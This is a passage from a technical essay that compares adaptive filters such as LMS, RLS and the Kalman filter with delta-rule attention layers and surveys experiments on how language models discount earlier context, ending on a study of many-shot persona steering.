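| 0.975 | 2.03 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.07 |

At ρ = 0.8, LMS and RLS barely beat a method that ignores the data, and at 0.85 RLS does worse. The gated layer also gains little at ρ = 0.8, because the target changes so fast that there is little to learn.

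The effect of tuning LMS is easy to calculate. If W is the error from predicting zero, the LMS recursion for ten Gaussian inputs with unit variance settles at an error of

W(1 − ρ) / [(1 − ρ + ρμ)(1 − 6μ)]

At ρ = 0.95 the best gain is about 0.057, and the error falls to 0.75, still slightly above the gated layer's 0.67. At ρ = 0.975 the best gain is about 0.07, and the error is 0.94, below the gated layer's 1.07. These figures only approximate the simulations, because for a gain of 0.01 the formula differs from the reported LMS errors by up to 15 percent. They still suggest that much of the gated layer's apparent advantage came from tuning, and that LMS with the best gain has the lower error when the target moves slowly.

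The reversal occurs because the gated layer adds up products of inputs and outputs without subtracting what it could already predict. Random variation in the inputs therefore disturbs its estimate in proportion to the full size of the target, whereas in LMS the disturbance is proportional only to the remaining error. The gated layer does better on a fast-moving target because it learns during training to scale its predictions towards zero, which plain LMS doesn't do.

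A Kalman filter given ρ would combine both advantages. The outputs in this task contain no noise, so each example reduces the remaining error variance by at least a tenth on average. The filter's error would be at most 0.53 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.69 at ρ = 0.975. One gated layer is therefore a usable tracker, but its error is noticeably higher than that of the best one.

### The delta rule is LMS

Some other attention layers do subtract their current prediction from each new value before updating their memory. Suppose a layer's memory returns 2 for a key of length 1, and the text now pairs that key with the value 5. Linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so the memory then returns 7. DeltaNet, one of the layers that subtract, first computes the error, 5 − 2 = 3, and adds a fraction β of it to the old value. With β = 0.5 the memory then returns 3.5, and with β = 1 it returns 5.

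In symbols, DeltaNet's update is

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

This is the LMS update w ← w + μex in different notation. The key is the input, the value is the target, v − Sk is the prediction error, and β, the write strength, is the gain. Since the value is a list of numbers, S contains one LMS filter for each number, all with the same inputs. The name comes from the delta rule, another term for Widrow and Hoff's 1960 correction. The network computes β from each token, whereas the gain of a classical LMS filter is constant.

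*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes this update as gradient descent on the squared error for the latest key and value, performed as the model processes its input. It also mentions a layer that fits the entire history instead, and likens the difference between the two to the difference between LMS and RLS.

Their own layer, Gated DeltaNet, adds forgetting. They write α for the factor that multiplies the old memory, but it plays the role of λ:

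S ← λS + β(v − λSk)kᵀ

Engineers call this pull towards zero "leakage". The Kalman filter for the room with a thermostat has the same form, but it computes its gain from known variances. Gated DeltaNet computes both β and λ from the text, so a token can trigger a large correction or clear most of the memory.

Yang and colleagues tested these layers in models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding one fact in a long text and asking for it later. When the surrounding text was about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet retrieved the fact 98.8 percent of the time and Gated DeltaNet 91.8 percent. Mamba2, which has a decay factor but no error correction, retrieved it 30.4 percent of the time. When the surrounding text was about 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet fell to 18.6 percent, while Mamba2 scored 56.2 percent and Gated DeltaNet 92.2 percent. Forgetting does harm when there is little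 else to store, but it helps when the text keeps filling a fixed-size memory, because it clears out associations that would otherwise interfere with each other.

Forgetting in such a layer depends on content as well as age. Each token multiplies the whole memory by λ, and a token whose key matches a stored association also overwrites a fraction β of it. With λ = 0.999, 90 percent of an old association remains after a hundred tokens with unrelated keys, but a single token with the same key and β = 0.5 removes half of it. A drift formula with one fixed effective memory would leave out this dependence on content, even for a model built entirely from such layers.

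Kimi Delta Attention, a later design, forgets even more selectively. It gives each feature of the keys its own decay factor, so the layer can retain some kinds of information while quickly discarding others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The write strength remains a single number for each token. If all the decay factors are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

### What the stability limit does in these layers

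Gated DeltaNet rescales every key to length 1, so the LMS stability range of 0 to 2 applies to its write strength, β. Peng and Vidal also give a convergence theorem for this range. Yang and colleagues normally keep β between 0 and 1, so a write never overshoots.

Values of β between 1 and 2 overshoot, which an engineer building an echo canceller would usually avoid, but they can be useful in a language model. If β is 2 and the new value is zero, the update reverses the sign of the stored value. A layer can flip the sign each time it sees some symbol to record whether it has seen an odd or even number of them. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) extends Kimi Delta Attention to allow β between 0 and 2 and decay factors between −1 and 1. Within these ranges, the factor that multiplies the memory's old contents can't enlarge them, although a newly written value can still add to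 them. With β above 2, the old contents can grow at each update.

The layer runs the LMS formula when it counts odd and even symbols, but this counting isn't estimation in any useful sense. Whether a trained layer is tracking something therefore depends on the keys, values and write strengths the network has learned to produce, not on the formula alone.

By September 2026 these layers were in wide use. Siems and colleagues' examples include recent models from Alibaba's Qwen team, which use Gated DeltaNet, and models from Moonshot's Kimi team, Z.ai, inclusionAI and Upstage, which use Kimi Delta Attention. They list no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so we can't tell from their list whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini use these layers. The designs are still changing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) proposes a second direction in which a linear attention layer can erase.

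Many developers combine such layers with ordinary attention. On real retrieval tasks with inputs of up to 2,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues' pure Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6 percent, compared with 37.0 percent for a standard transformer. Two hybrids that added attention over a sliding window of 2,000 tokens averaged 39.0 and 40.1 percent. In a hybrid, a message from early in the conversation can affect the output through the filter-like memory, attention or both.

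### Transformers that match a Kalman filter

Standard transformers can also learn to predict systems whose state changes over time. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained a 32-layer transformer with softmax attention on simulated systems. Each system had a hidden state of eight numbers that changed at every step, and the network received noisy measurements of it. In the main experiments, the context also included the rule for how the state changed and the noise levels. The network's weights stayed fixed during testing.

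By average squared difference, the network's predictions for one family of systems were closer to the Kalman filter's than to those of the other classical algorithms tested. For a second family, whose systems were always stable, its predictions were closest to gradient descent's in short contexts and approached the Kalman filter's as the context grew towards 40 measurements. Hiding the noise sizes made little difference.

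When the rule of motion was hidden as well, the network's predictions with eight hidden numbers became closest to those of gradient descent, which treats the target as fixed, but with two hidden numbers they again approached those of a Kalman filter that had the information the network lacked. A chat resembles this harder condition, because nobody tells the model how fast a user's wishes change or how noisy each message is. Matching a fully informed Kalman filter is therefore weak evidence about conversation, and the failure with eight hidden numbers suggests that a model may track a user's changing wishes poorly.

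On a nonlinear system, smaller transformers behaved more like gradient descent or ordinary regression, while larger ones behaved more like filters that model the movement. On a simulated target that turned at an unknown rate, the transformer had a lower error than the nonlinear version of the Kalman filter and a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at once.

Akram and Vikalo also show how to break a Kalman filter into multiplications, divisions and other operations that attention layers can approximate. They say this proves what a transformer could compute in principle. It doesn't show that training produces those steps.

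### Changing radio channels

*In-Context Learning for Non-Stationary MIMO Equalization* (Jiang, Qin and Zhu, 2025) applies the LMS rule to a practical tracking problem. A radio receiver with several antennas has to undo the distortion added along the path from the transmitter, and this path changes as people and vehicles move. The researchers simulated two transmitting and two receiving antennas, gave a small transformer 20 pairs of transmitted and received signals, and asked it to recover the next transmitted signal.

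They derived a layer from LMS, with the same update as DeltaNet's, and compared it with softmax attention. The LMS layer was at least as accurate. Both beat a standard linear method that knows the channel exactly. However, each transmitted symbol could take only four values, which a network can exploit and a linear method can't, so beating the linear method isn't a sign of unusually good tracking.

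The channel model also makes it harder to compare fast and slow drift. At ρ = 0.9 and the noise level in the experiment, the channel's average power falls to about a fortieth of its starting value after 20 steps. Errors were higher at low ρ, but the weaker signal accounts for some of the increase.

Two variations follow filter theory closely. In the first, the layer takes several gradient steps on each sample. With keys of length 1, M steps with write strength β equal one step with strength 1 − (1 − β)ᴹ, so three steps at 0.2 equal one at about 0.49. More steps helped at first, then stopped helping or did harm, as expected when the gain is too high for the noise. The second divides each error by its own size, much as the sign algorithm does. It was more accurate than plain LMS when the receiver recorded signals so coarsely that large errors were common.

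### Objections to the comparison

A standard attention layer goes through all the earlier tokens again for each new one, whereas an adaptive filter updates a running estimate. This difference need not affect the predictions, because the filter's current estimate is also a function of all past data. RLS, for example, gives the same answer as a weighted regression that starts from scratch at every step, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their predictions alone.

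The weights matter more, because softmax assigns them by how well each item matches the query, not by its age. Suppose a context contains 30 curt replies followed by 10 warm ones, and the current query matches all 40 equally well. The warm replies get 25 percent of the weight, whereas a filter with a constant gain of 0.1 would give them 65 percent. With equal matches, softmax attention behaves like RLS without forgetting, whose gain falls as evidence accumulates, so a long history makes the model slower to change. Transformers have information about position, so training can add a preference for recent tokens, but the softmax formula doesn't impose one.

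Von Oswald and colleagues repeated their comparison using softmax attention and other standard components. After slight changes to the architecture, they still found similarities to gradient descent, but the match was worse than with linear attention.

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so matching outputs don't show which algorithm a network uses. This is a particular problem for comparisons with a Kalman filter, which makes the best possible predictions for a linear system with Gaussian noise. Any network that predicts such a system well must produce nearly the same numbers, whatever it does internally. Von Oswald and colleagues' comparison of the trained matrices is stronger evidence, but it covers one linear layer and networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. In five-layer networks with separate matrices for each layer, the same simple averaging increased the error.

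For predicting drift, the algorithm may not matter as long as the relation between context and behaviour has the right form. It becomes important in situations unlike those in training, where two methods that used to agree can give different results. Akram and Vikalo's network stayed close to the Kalman filter when they changed the distribution of the measurement inputs. That result is encouraging, but the test was modest, because a conversation far longer or stranger than any training text is a bigger departure.

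Findings from networks trained on regression also may not apply to networks trained on text. In the regression studies, the networks were trained on millions of tasks for which some form of estimation was the best strategy. Predicting text also takes many other skills, including copying a name, closing a bracket and recognising a familiar genre. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their results concern small transformers and simple problems, and that gradient descent may be one of several mechanisms behind in-context learning. The GPT-2 experiments don't show that the findings apply to ordinary language models, because Qin and colleagues replaced the model's attention and then trained it on the tasks in question.

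This objection applies fully to models that use only softmax attention, but only partly to models with delta-rule layers, because those layers apply the LMS update to every token, whether it belongs to a regression problem or a poem. It remains uncertain what the stored associations represent.

The last difficulty concerns persona, the main interest here. A delta-rule layer learns which value to return for a given key, but a persona is a tendency that shows in replies on many subjects. Evidence about it therefore has to carry over between subjects, which in a single layer depends on how similar the keys are. Suppose one message writes an association with a strength of 0.5, and a later query on a different subject has an overlap of 0.3 with its key. The write then changes the result of that query by 15 percent of the original error (0.5 × 0.3). With no overlap, the change would be zero, and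 that layer would not make an answer about cooking any more curt, however many curt answers about code accumulated.

A deep network could produce the necessary overlap. Von Oswald and colleagues show that attention can perform regression on features that an ordinary network layer has computed from the tokens, instead of on the raw inputs. One of these features could represent bluntness or warmth regardless of subject, and messages on different subjects would then count as evidence about the same quantity. None of the experiments on regression, moving systems or radio channels tests for such a feature. One could test for it directly by filling a context with curt answers about code, asking a question about cooking, and comparing the reply with the one given after curt answers about cooking.

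## How quickly language models discount earlier context

When the bias of a coin changes partway through a list of flips, small language models adjust their predictions roughly as a filter with exponential forgetting would. The best-fitting forgetting factors correspond to memories of about one to eleven flips. But these factors don't apply to other inputs. Old flips keep much more influence in steady sequences, models adjust faster after repeated changes, and models can recite passages word for word from tens of thousands of tokens earlier. A fitted factor therefore describes a model's response to one kind of prompt, not the stable property of the model that the second premise requires.

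### A coin that changes halfway

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of 100 coin flips, written out in words. The first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads, and the last 50 from a coin with a 25 percent chance. At each step, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to heads on the next flip.

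They compared these probabilities with a Bayesian estimate, which combines a prior with the evidence according to the rules of probability. For a coin this takes only two running counts, H for heads and T for tails, whose starting values express the prior. To discount old flips, the researchers multiply both counts by λ at each step and then add 1 to the count for the latest result. After a head, for example:

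H ← λH + 1

T ← λT

estimate = H / (H + T)

If λ is 1, the estimate after 100 flips is still about 50 percent. If λ is below 1, H + T settles at 1/(1−λ), the effective memory, and the rule becomes least mean squares (LMS) with a gain of 1−λ.

For each model, Gupta and colleagues found the λ that best reproduced its predictions. The last two columns follow from λ.

| Model | Fitted λ | Effective memory (flips) | Gain |
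|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.09 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, generally shortens the model's memory. It did so for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral's memory more than tripled, and three pairs of base and tuned models are too few to establish a rule.

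For one change of this size in 100 flips, a constant memory of about nine flips best balances lag and noise, so the filters fitted to the base Llama model and Phi-2 are close to ideal. The filter fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama model has about three times their average squared error, which is no better than never forgetting. After any head, regardless of the earlier flips, its estimated chance of another head is above 50 percent. This looks more like a tendency to repeat the latest result than like tracking a coin.

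The models also started with a bias towards heads. Telling a base model that the coin was unfair barely changed its predictions, and it usually still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably. Gupta and colleagues therefore attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. In a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference to how well they used the examples.

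### A die and a shifting average

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) ran a similar test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In one task, a loaded die began to favour a different face at roll 51 of 100. In the other, the models saw numbers drawn with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 2, which changed to −2 from the 51st number onwards.

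Their filter keeps a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. Before each new observation, it raises this distribution to the power λ, which flattens it and so weakens the old evidence. In the number task, the filter is RLS with a single weight.

The best λ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower after instruction tuning. For Mistral this is the opposite of the coin result, so the effect of instruction tuning seems to depend on the task or the prompt. The values of λ from the two studies are also not directly comparable. With a flat prior, Zhang and colleagues' rule permanently keeps one count for each possible outcome, while Gupta and colleagues' rule lets the prior fade. For a coin and a λ of 0.47, seeing a head instead of a tail raises the next estimated probability of heads by 53 percentage points under Gupta and colleagues' rule, but by only 26 under Zhang and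 colleagues' rule.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the prediction error into two parts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. "Update divergence" is the distance from the model's predictions to those of the best-fitting filter, and "model misspecification divergence" is the distance from that filter's predictions to the truth. Update divergence was typically less than 13 percent of the total, which they take as evidence that the models are competent at updating their predictions while discounting earlier context.

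This evidence is weaker than it seems. A jump from 2 to −2 makes any filter badly wrong for a few steps, which inflates the misspecification divergence and makes the other divergence look small by comparison. The two divergences also don't generally add up to the model's own distance from the truth. A stronger test would fit a rival explanation to the same predictions and check which fits better, but the comparison covers only discounted filters and the ordinary filter with λ = 1.

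The two studies give conflicting evidence about whether attention is related to the quality of inference. Gupta and colleagues found that attention to a block of flips was practically uncorrelated with the quality of the estimate, with coefficients of 0.02 and −0.03. Zhang and colleagues likewise list among their contributions that the quality of inference is "decoupled" from the size of attention scores. But in their results section, they report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and update divergence for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, and describe attention as a primary modulator of how faithfully the model updates. They computed that correlation across the steps of the sequence, so it could arise simply because both quantities change as the list of rolls gets longer. Neither study shows which part of the network does the discounting.

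### Three explanations for one curve

If a model adjusts quickly after a single change in its context, it may be discounting earlier text at a constant rate, or it may be detecting the change or favouring recent text regardless of content.

Suppose a detector starts with odds of 1 to 50 that a coin has switched from 75 percent heads to 25 percent. Each tail multiplies these odds by 3, and each head divides them by 3. After a real change, about three in four flips are tails, so the odds triple about every two flips and become even after about seven. The forgetting filter fitted to the base Llama model closes half the gap between the old and new percentages in five or six flips. In a single sequence, the detector's prediction switches more abruptly than the filter's, but it switches at different times in different sequences, so its average over many sequences is also a smooth curve.

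Attention can implement a change-point detector. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can approximate the best Bayesian prediction for a regression task whose rule changes once at an unknown point. In the paper's construction, an early layer computes running totals of the data. Subtracting the total up to a candidate change point from the latest total leaves the total for the data since that point. Later layers fit a rule to each segment and average the predictions, giving more weight to change points that explain the data better.

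They also trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule changed between the 10th and the 20th. The networks' errors closely followed those of the Bayesian average. In one variant, the researchers marked the change point in advance and made the second rule roughly the negative of the first. The network then used the old examples to predict the new ones. No forgetting factor between 0 and 1 can do this, because it can reduce the weight on old examples but can't make that weight negative.

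A control in which the coin never changes would show whether a model forgets at a constant rate or only after detecting a change. An experimenter could draw all 100 flips from one coin, alter a single flip at different distances from the end, and measure how much the next prediction moves. If the model forgets at a constant rate with λ at 0.88, the latest flip should carry 12 percent of the weight and the one ten places earlier about 3 percent. If it forgets only after detecting a change and has detected none, every flip should carry about 1 percent.

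A preference for recent text would also show up in this control, but inserting neutral sentences between the flips could isolate it. A filter that forgets once per observation would give each flip the same weight as before. If distance in tokens matters, the older flips should lose influence, because the added sentences push them further back.

### Steady sequences

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to this control in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave chat models a record of up to 64 flips from a steady coin, followed by 16 new flips. They compared how strongly the models' predictions depended on the old record and on the new flips, and used this to calculate how many new flips the record was worth. An ideal observer would count a record of 64 flips as 64 new flips.

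In Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of the next flip, the record was worth 17 flips, and lengthening it beyond 32 flips hardly raised its value, as expected with forgetting. But a constant λ would have to be about 0.96 to produce that value, giving an effective memory of 26 flips. Gupta and colleagues fitted a factor of 0.47 to the instruction-tuned version of this model. At that rate, 16 new flips would reduce the old record's weight to about five millionths of what it was. The two studies used different prompts, but a stable λ could not vary this much.

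In another test, Li, Wu and colleagues blocked all positions after the record from attending to its first 48 flips. This removed about two thirds of the record's effect on the prediction. The block would have had little effect if the last two or eight flips had determined the prediction.

Recency alone can't explain their results either, because the layout of the text also affects how much a flip counts. The 16 new flips changed Llama's prediction when they appeared on a separate line, but had no effect when they continued the line of the old record, even though they were then the latest flips in the record. An observer that weighted all 80 flips equally would have raised its prediction by about 0.2 points for each extra percentage point of heads among the new flips, and a filter with a short memory would have raised it by nearly a full point.

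The researchers also asked nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, how many heads they expected in the next 100 flips or how likely heads was on the next one. The models gave a record of 64 flips the weight of only 20 to 53 flips, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the record the weight of 58 to 67 flips, so the discount nearly disappeared. Two recent proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave it a weight close to 64, Claude with a reasoning step that users can't turn off. Keeping a written tally works for coin flips, but is harder to do for something like how curt a conversation has been.

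### Tests of order and uncertainty

If a coin's bias never changes, the order of its flips carries no information, and a Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed bias ignores the order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this called the martingale property. They let a model continue a sequence with its own predictions and checked whether the average prediction stayed the same.

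Most models passed with 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers scattered around a fixed mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that paired a symptom with a disease.

These failures are evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but not evidence of forgetting. A constant-gain filter also has the martingale property. If it estimates a 70 percent chance of heads and the next flip is drawn with that probability, the possible upward and downward corrections cancel on average.

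Falck and colleagues' test of uncertainty is more informative, because it measures how much the generated continuations differ from one another. This spread shrinks as the observed sequence grows for a Bayesian learner, but not for a filter with a short memory, because a few generated flips can pull the filter's estimate far from where it started. The spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but at close to that rate in Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model. The Mistral-7B result is hard to reconcile with a constant memory of three flips.

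Forgetting is also not built into the transformer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports an experiment with small transformers trained on steady coin flips and traces their sensitivity to order to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. Without positional encoding, the networks made the same prediction for any order of the same flips. With any of four common encodings, the variance of the predicted probability across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, whereas a filter with a λ of 0.88 would have a variance of about 10⁻². The networks thus learned almost no forgetting from steady data, which suggests that any forgetting in a pretrained model comes largely from its training text.

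*Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) adds a theorem about longer contexts, which assumes that the effect of swapping two neighbouring items on a prediction's log odds falls as a power of their position. If the power is greater than 1, the effect of shuffling the whole context stays bounded as the context grows. If it is exactly 1, the effect can grow with the logarithm of the context's length, and below 1 it can grow faster. Exponential forgetting declines faster than any power, so under it, shuffling a context several times longer than the effective memory should have no more effect than shuffling a shorter one.

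### Repeated changes and changes of task

A constant λ implies that a model adjusts at the same speed every time. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested Llama-3.2-1B with 1,000 numbers scattered around 300, followed by numbers scattered around 700. The model's average prediction moved to 700 quickly, but the spread of its predictions widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value.

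A single forgetting filter can produce both speeds. Once old numbers carry only 5 percent of the weight, its average is already 680, but its spread is still a third too wide. Sarfati and colleagues show that the model adjusted much faster than a Bayesian observer that assumes no change. This rules out equal weighting of old and new numbers, but doesn't show whether the model gradually forgets old numbers or detects the change.

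In a longer experiment, Sarfati and colleagues alternated between two sources in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and the model adjusted faster at later switches than at early ones. They call this early evidence that the model learns the pattern of switching, though attention might also be retrieving the earlier block that resembles the current numbers. A constant λ doesn't fit the result under either explanation. A model might similarly adjust faster each time a user switches back and forth between two styles.

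Some theory predicts loss of influence without any forgetting by age. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse one layer of linear attention that reads several regression tasks in a row. With many examples and simple inputs, the layer's estimate after t tasks is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₜ) / t

where w₁ to wₜ are the correct weights of the tasks. If the first task has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, the estimate after both is 0.5, which is wrong for either. The text describes the layer's weights as decaying with distance, but this formula weights every task equally. The first task loses influence only because its share falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, which is dilution.

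Their test on a pretrained model points to recency instead. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 19 examples of classifying sentences as positive or negative, then 19 of sorting news by topic. Accuracy on the news task was 68.4 percent with the sentiment examples and 66.8 percent without them. Accuracy on the sentiment task, tested at the end of the prompt, was 92.2 percent without the news examples but 53.6 percent with them, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. Equal weighting predicts that the tasks disturb each other equally, but only the earlier one suffered. Because the tasks differ and sentiment always came first, confirming that recency was the cause would require an experiment in the reverse order.

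### Early text and exact recall

Under exponential forgetting, text at the start of a long context should have the least influence. But earlier research cited in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that models find relevant information most easily at the beginning or end of a prompt and least easily in the middle. The filter formula could include a fixed extra weight for the start of the context, but nothing in filter theory predicts one. This exception to exponential forgetting matters for chatbots because the system prompt is at the start of the context.

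Exact recall is even harder to explain with exponential forgetting. Du and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recite multiple-choice problems from prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, and it reproduced 970 of 1,000 without error. Even a λ of 0.9999 per token would leave a passage with only 5 percent of its original weight after 30,000 tokens, and a λ of 0.99 would leave it with practically none.

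A model that can recall earlier text exactly may still discount it in its estimates. For example, it might be able to recite the first coin flip in a list but give that flip little weight when predicting the next one. Exact recall shows that the old text is still available, so a later question or reminder can restore its full effect.

### Length with the relevant content held fixed

To test whether context length alone affects a model, Du and colleagues took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the information needed and the question. This made the context longer without changing the relevant content.

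With essays as filler, accuracy fell sharply even where recitation stayed nearly perfect. In the simplest task, adding up three of 50 listed numbers, Llama's accuracy fell 59 percentage points from a baseline of 96 percent within about 7,000 tokens. Because essays might distract a model, the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. The drop was smaller but was still 48 points at 30,000 tokens.

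Finally, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it at all. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the gap in position between the information and the question. Accuracy is in percent:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap | Llama-3.1-8B, gap of 30,000 | Mistral-7B, no gap | Mistral-7B, gap of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
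| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution of attention can't explain these losses, because masked filler takes no attention away from the relevant text. The distance between the information and the question can't be the whole cause either. Du and colleagues put 30,000 spaces before the information, leaving it directly before the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. Length therefore reduces performance by itself, and distracting content reduces it further.

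A classical filter has no equivalent of this effect. If no data arrive, its estimate stays the same and only its uncertainty grows. Du and colleagues connect the losses to a bias in training towards some positions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. On retrieval tasks with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, a version of Llama-2-7B trained for contexts up to that length scored 32 percent, while one trained for contexts twice as long scored 53 percent.

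Longer prompts can help when the added text is relevant. Montgomery and colleagues filled prompts with up to 511 worked examples and found that performance rose, levelled off and then collapsed once the prompt exceeded the model's limit. The proprietary models that Du and colleagues tested were less sensitive to padding with blank space. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

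These experiments all measure whether answers are correct, not tone, honesty or refusals. If a model's behaviour is as sensitive to length as its accuracy is, a long conversation could change that behaviour even if nothing in it showed a different persona. Experiments on drift therefore need to compare conversations of equal length.

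## Many-shot steering and the accumulation of evidence

When a context contains dozens of consistent examples of a persona, small language models take on that persona, and a formula with four fitted parameters predicts how quickly. This is good evidence for the third premise, that a model estimates behavioural dispositions, among other things, from its context. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because several rules for weighting old examples fit this kind of curve. Those rules make different predictions about longer contexts and about what a model does when the examples stop.

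### Five personas and up to 128 examples

For the main experiment in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

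Each persona has 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. A shot is one of these questions with the persona's answer. After N shots, the researchers ask the model a new question and record the probability it assigns to the persona's answer. The persona's answer is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that merely repeated the latest answer would score about 50 percent. To do better, it has to apply the persona to a new statement.

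The researchers averaged results over 100 random sequences of shots for each of 25 values of N from 0 to 128. The probability of the persona's answer started low and approached 100 percent as N increased. They had chosen personas for which they expected this increase, so the result doesn't show that every trait is as easy to change.

They combined the shots with activation steering. To make a steering vector, they averaged the model's activations over answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average over answers that don't. They then multiplied this vector by a strength m and added it to one layer's activations, which makes the persona more likely if m is positive and less likely if m is negative.

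### The law and its crossover point

The formula describes the log odds of the persona's answer:

log odds = s·m + b + c·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, s is the effect of one unit of steering, c sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the returns from further shots diminish.

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every shot fits the persona equally well, the log odds should rise linearly with the number of shots. Earlier studies had found that models improve more slowly than this, along a power law. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues therefore assume that the nth shot adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), which sums to approximately N^(1−α)/(1−α) over N shots. They took this discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*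 (2025), where it is based on how a network's loss falls during training. The exponent is thus an empirical assumption and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

The crossover point N* is the number of shots at which the persona's answer becomes as likely as its opposite. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [−(s·m + b)/c]^(1/(1−α))

If b is −4 (a prior probability of 1.8 percent), c = 1 and α = 0.5, then N* without steering is 4², or 16 shots. A steering term of +1 reduces it to 3², or 9, and a term of −1 raises it to 5², or 25. Steering against the persona delays the crossover by 9 shots, while equal steering toward it advances the crossover by only 7, because later shots add less. The first shot adds 1 unit of log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.13.

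For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four parameters to 725 averaged probabilities, covering 29 steering strengths and the 25 values of N. They then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit.

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

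The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few shots. It was 0.87 for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 when the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news, a task with three possible answers that took many more shots to learn.

Four parameters for 725 values leave little room for overfitting. But each fit left out at most three neighbouring steering strengths and included every number of shots, N. The predictions therefore test whether the effects of steering and shots add in log odds, but not whether a fit to the first 30 shots would predict the result after 100, which matters more for forecasting drift.

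At large steering strengths, the probability went to 50 percent even after many shots. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The researchers describe the change in behaviour as sudden, but it looks that way partly because shots are plotted on a compressed axis. In the example above, the probability rises almost steadily up to the crossover, by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points per shot. The change is more abrupt when α is closer to zero.

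### Three memory laws

The formula has no forgetting factor, so it should be compared with laws that have one. Suppose again that the prior log odds are −4 and each new shot brings 0.3 units of evidence. Without forgetting or discounting, the log odds would reach zero after 13.3 shots.

Under one law, forgetting also erases the prior. Each shot multiplies the whole of the current log odds, L, by λ and adds the new evidence:

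L ← λL + 0.3

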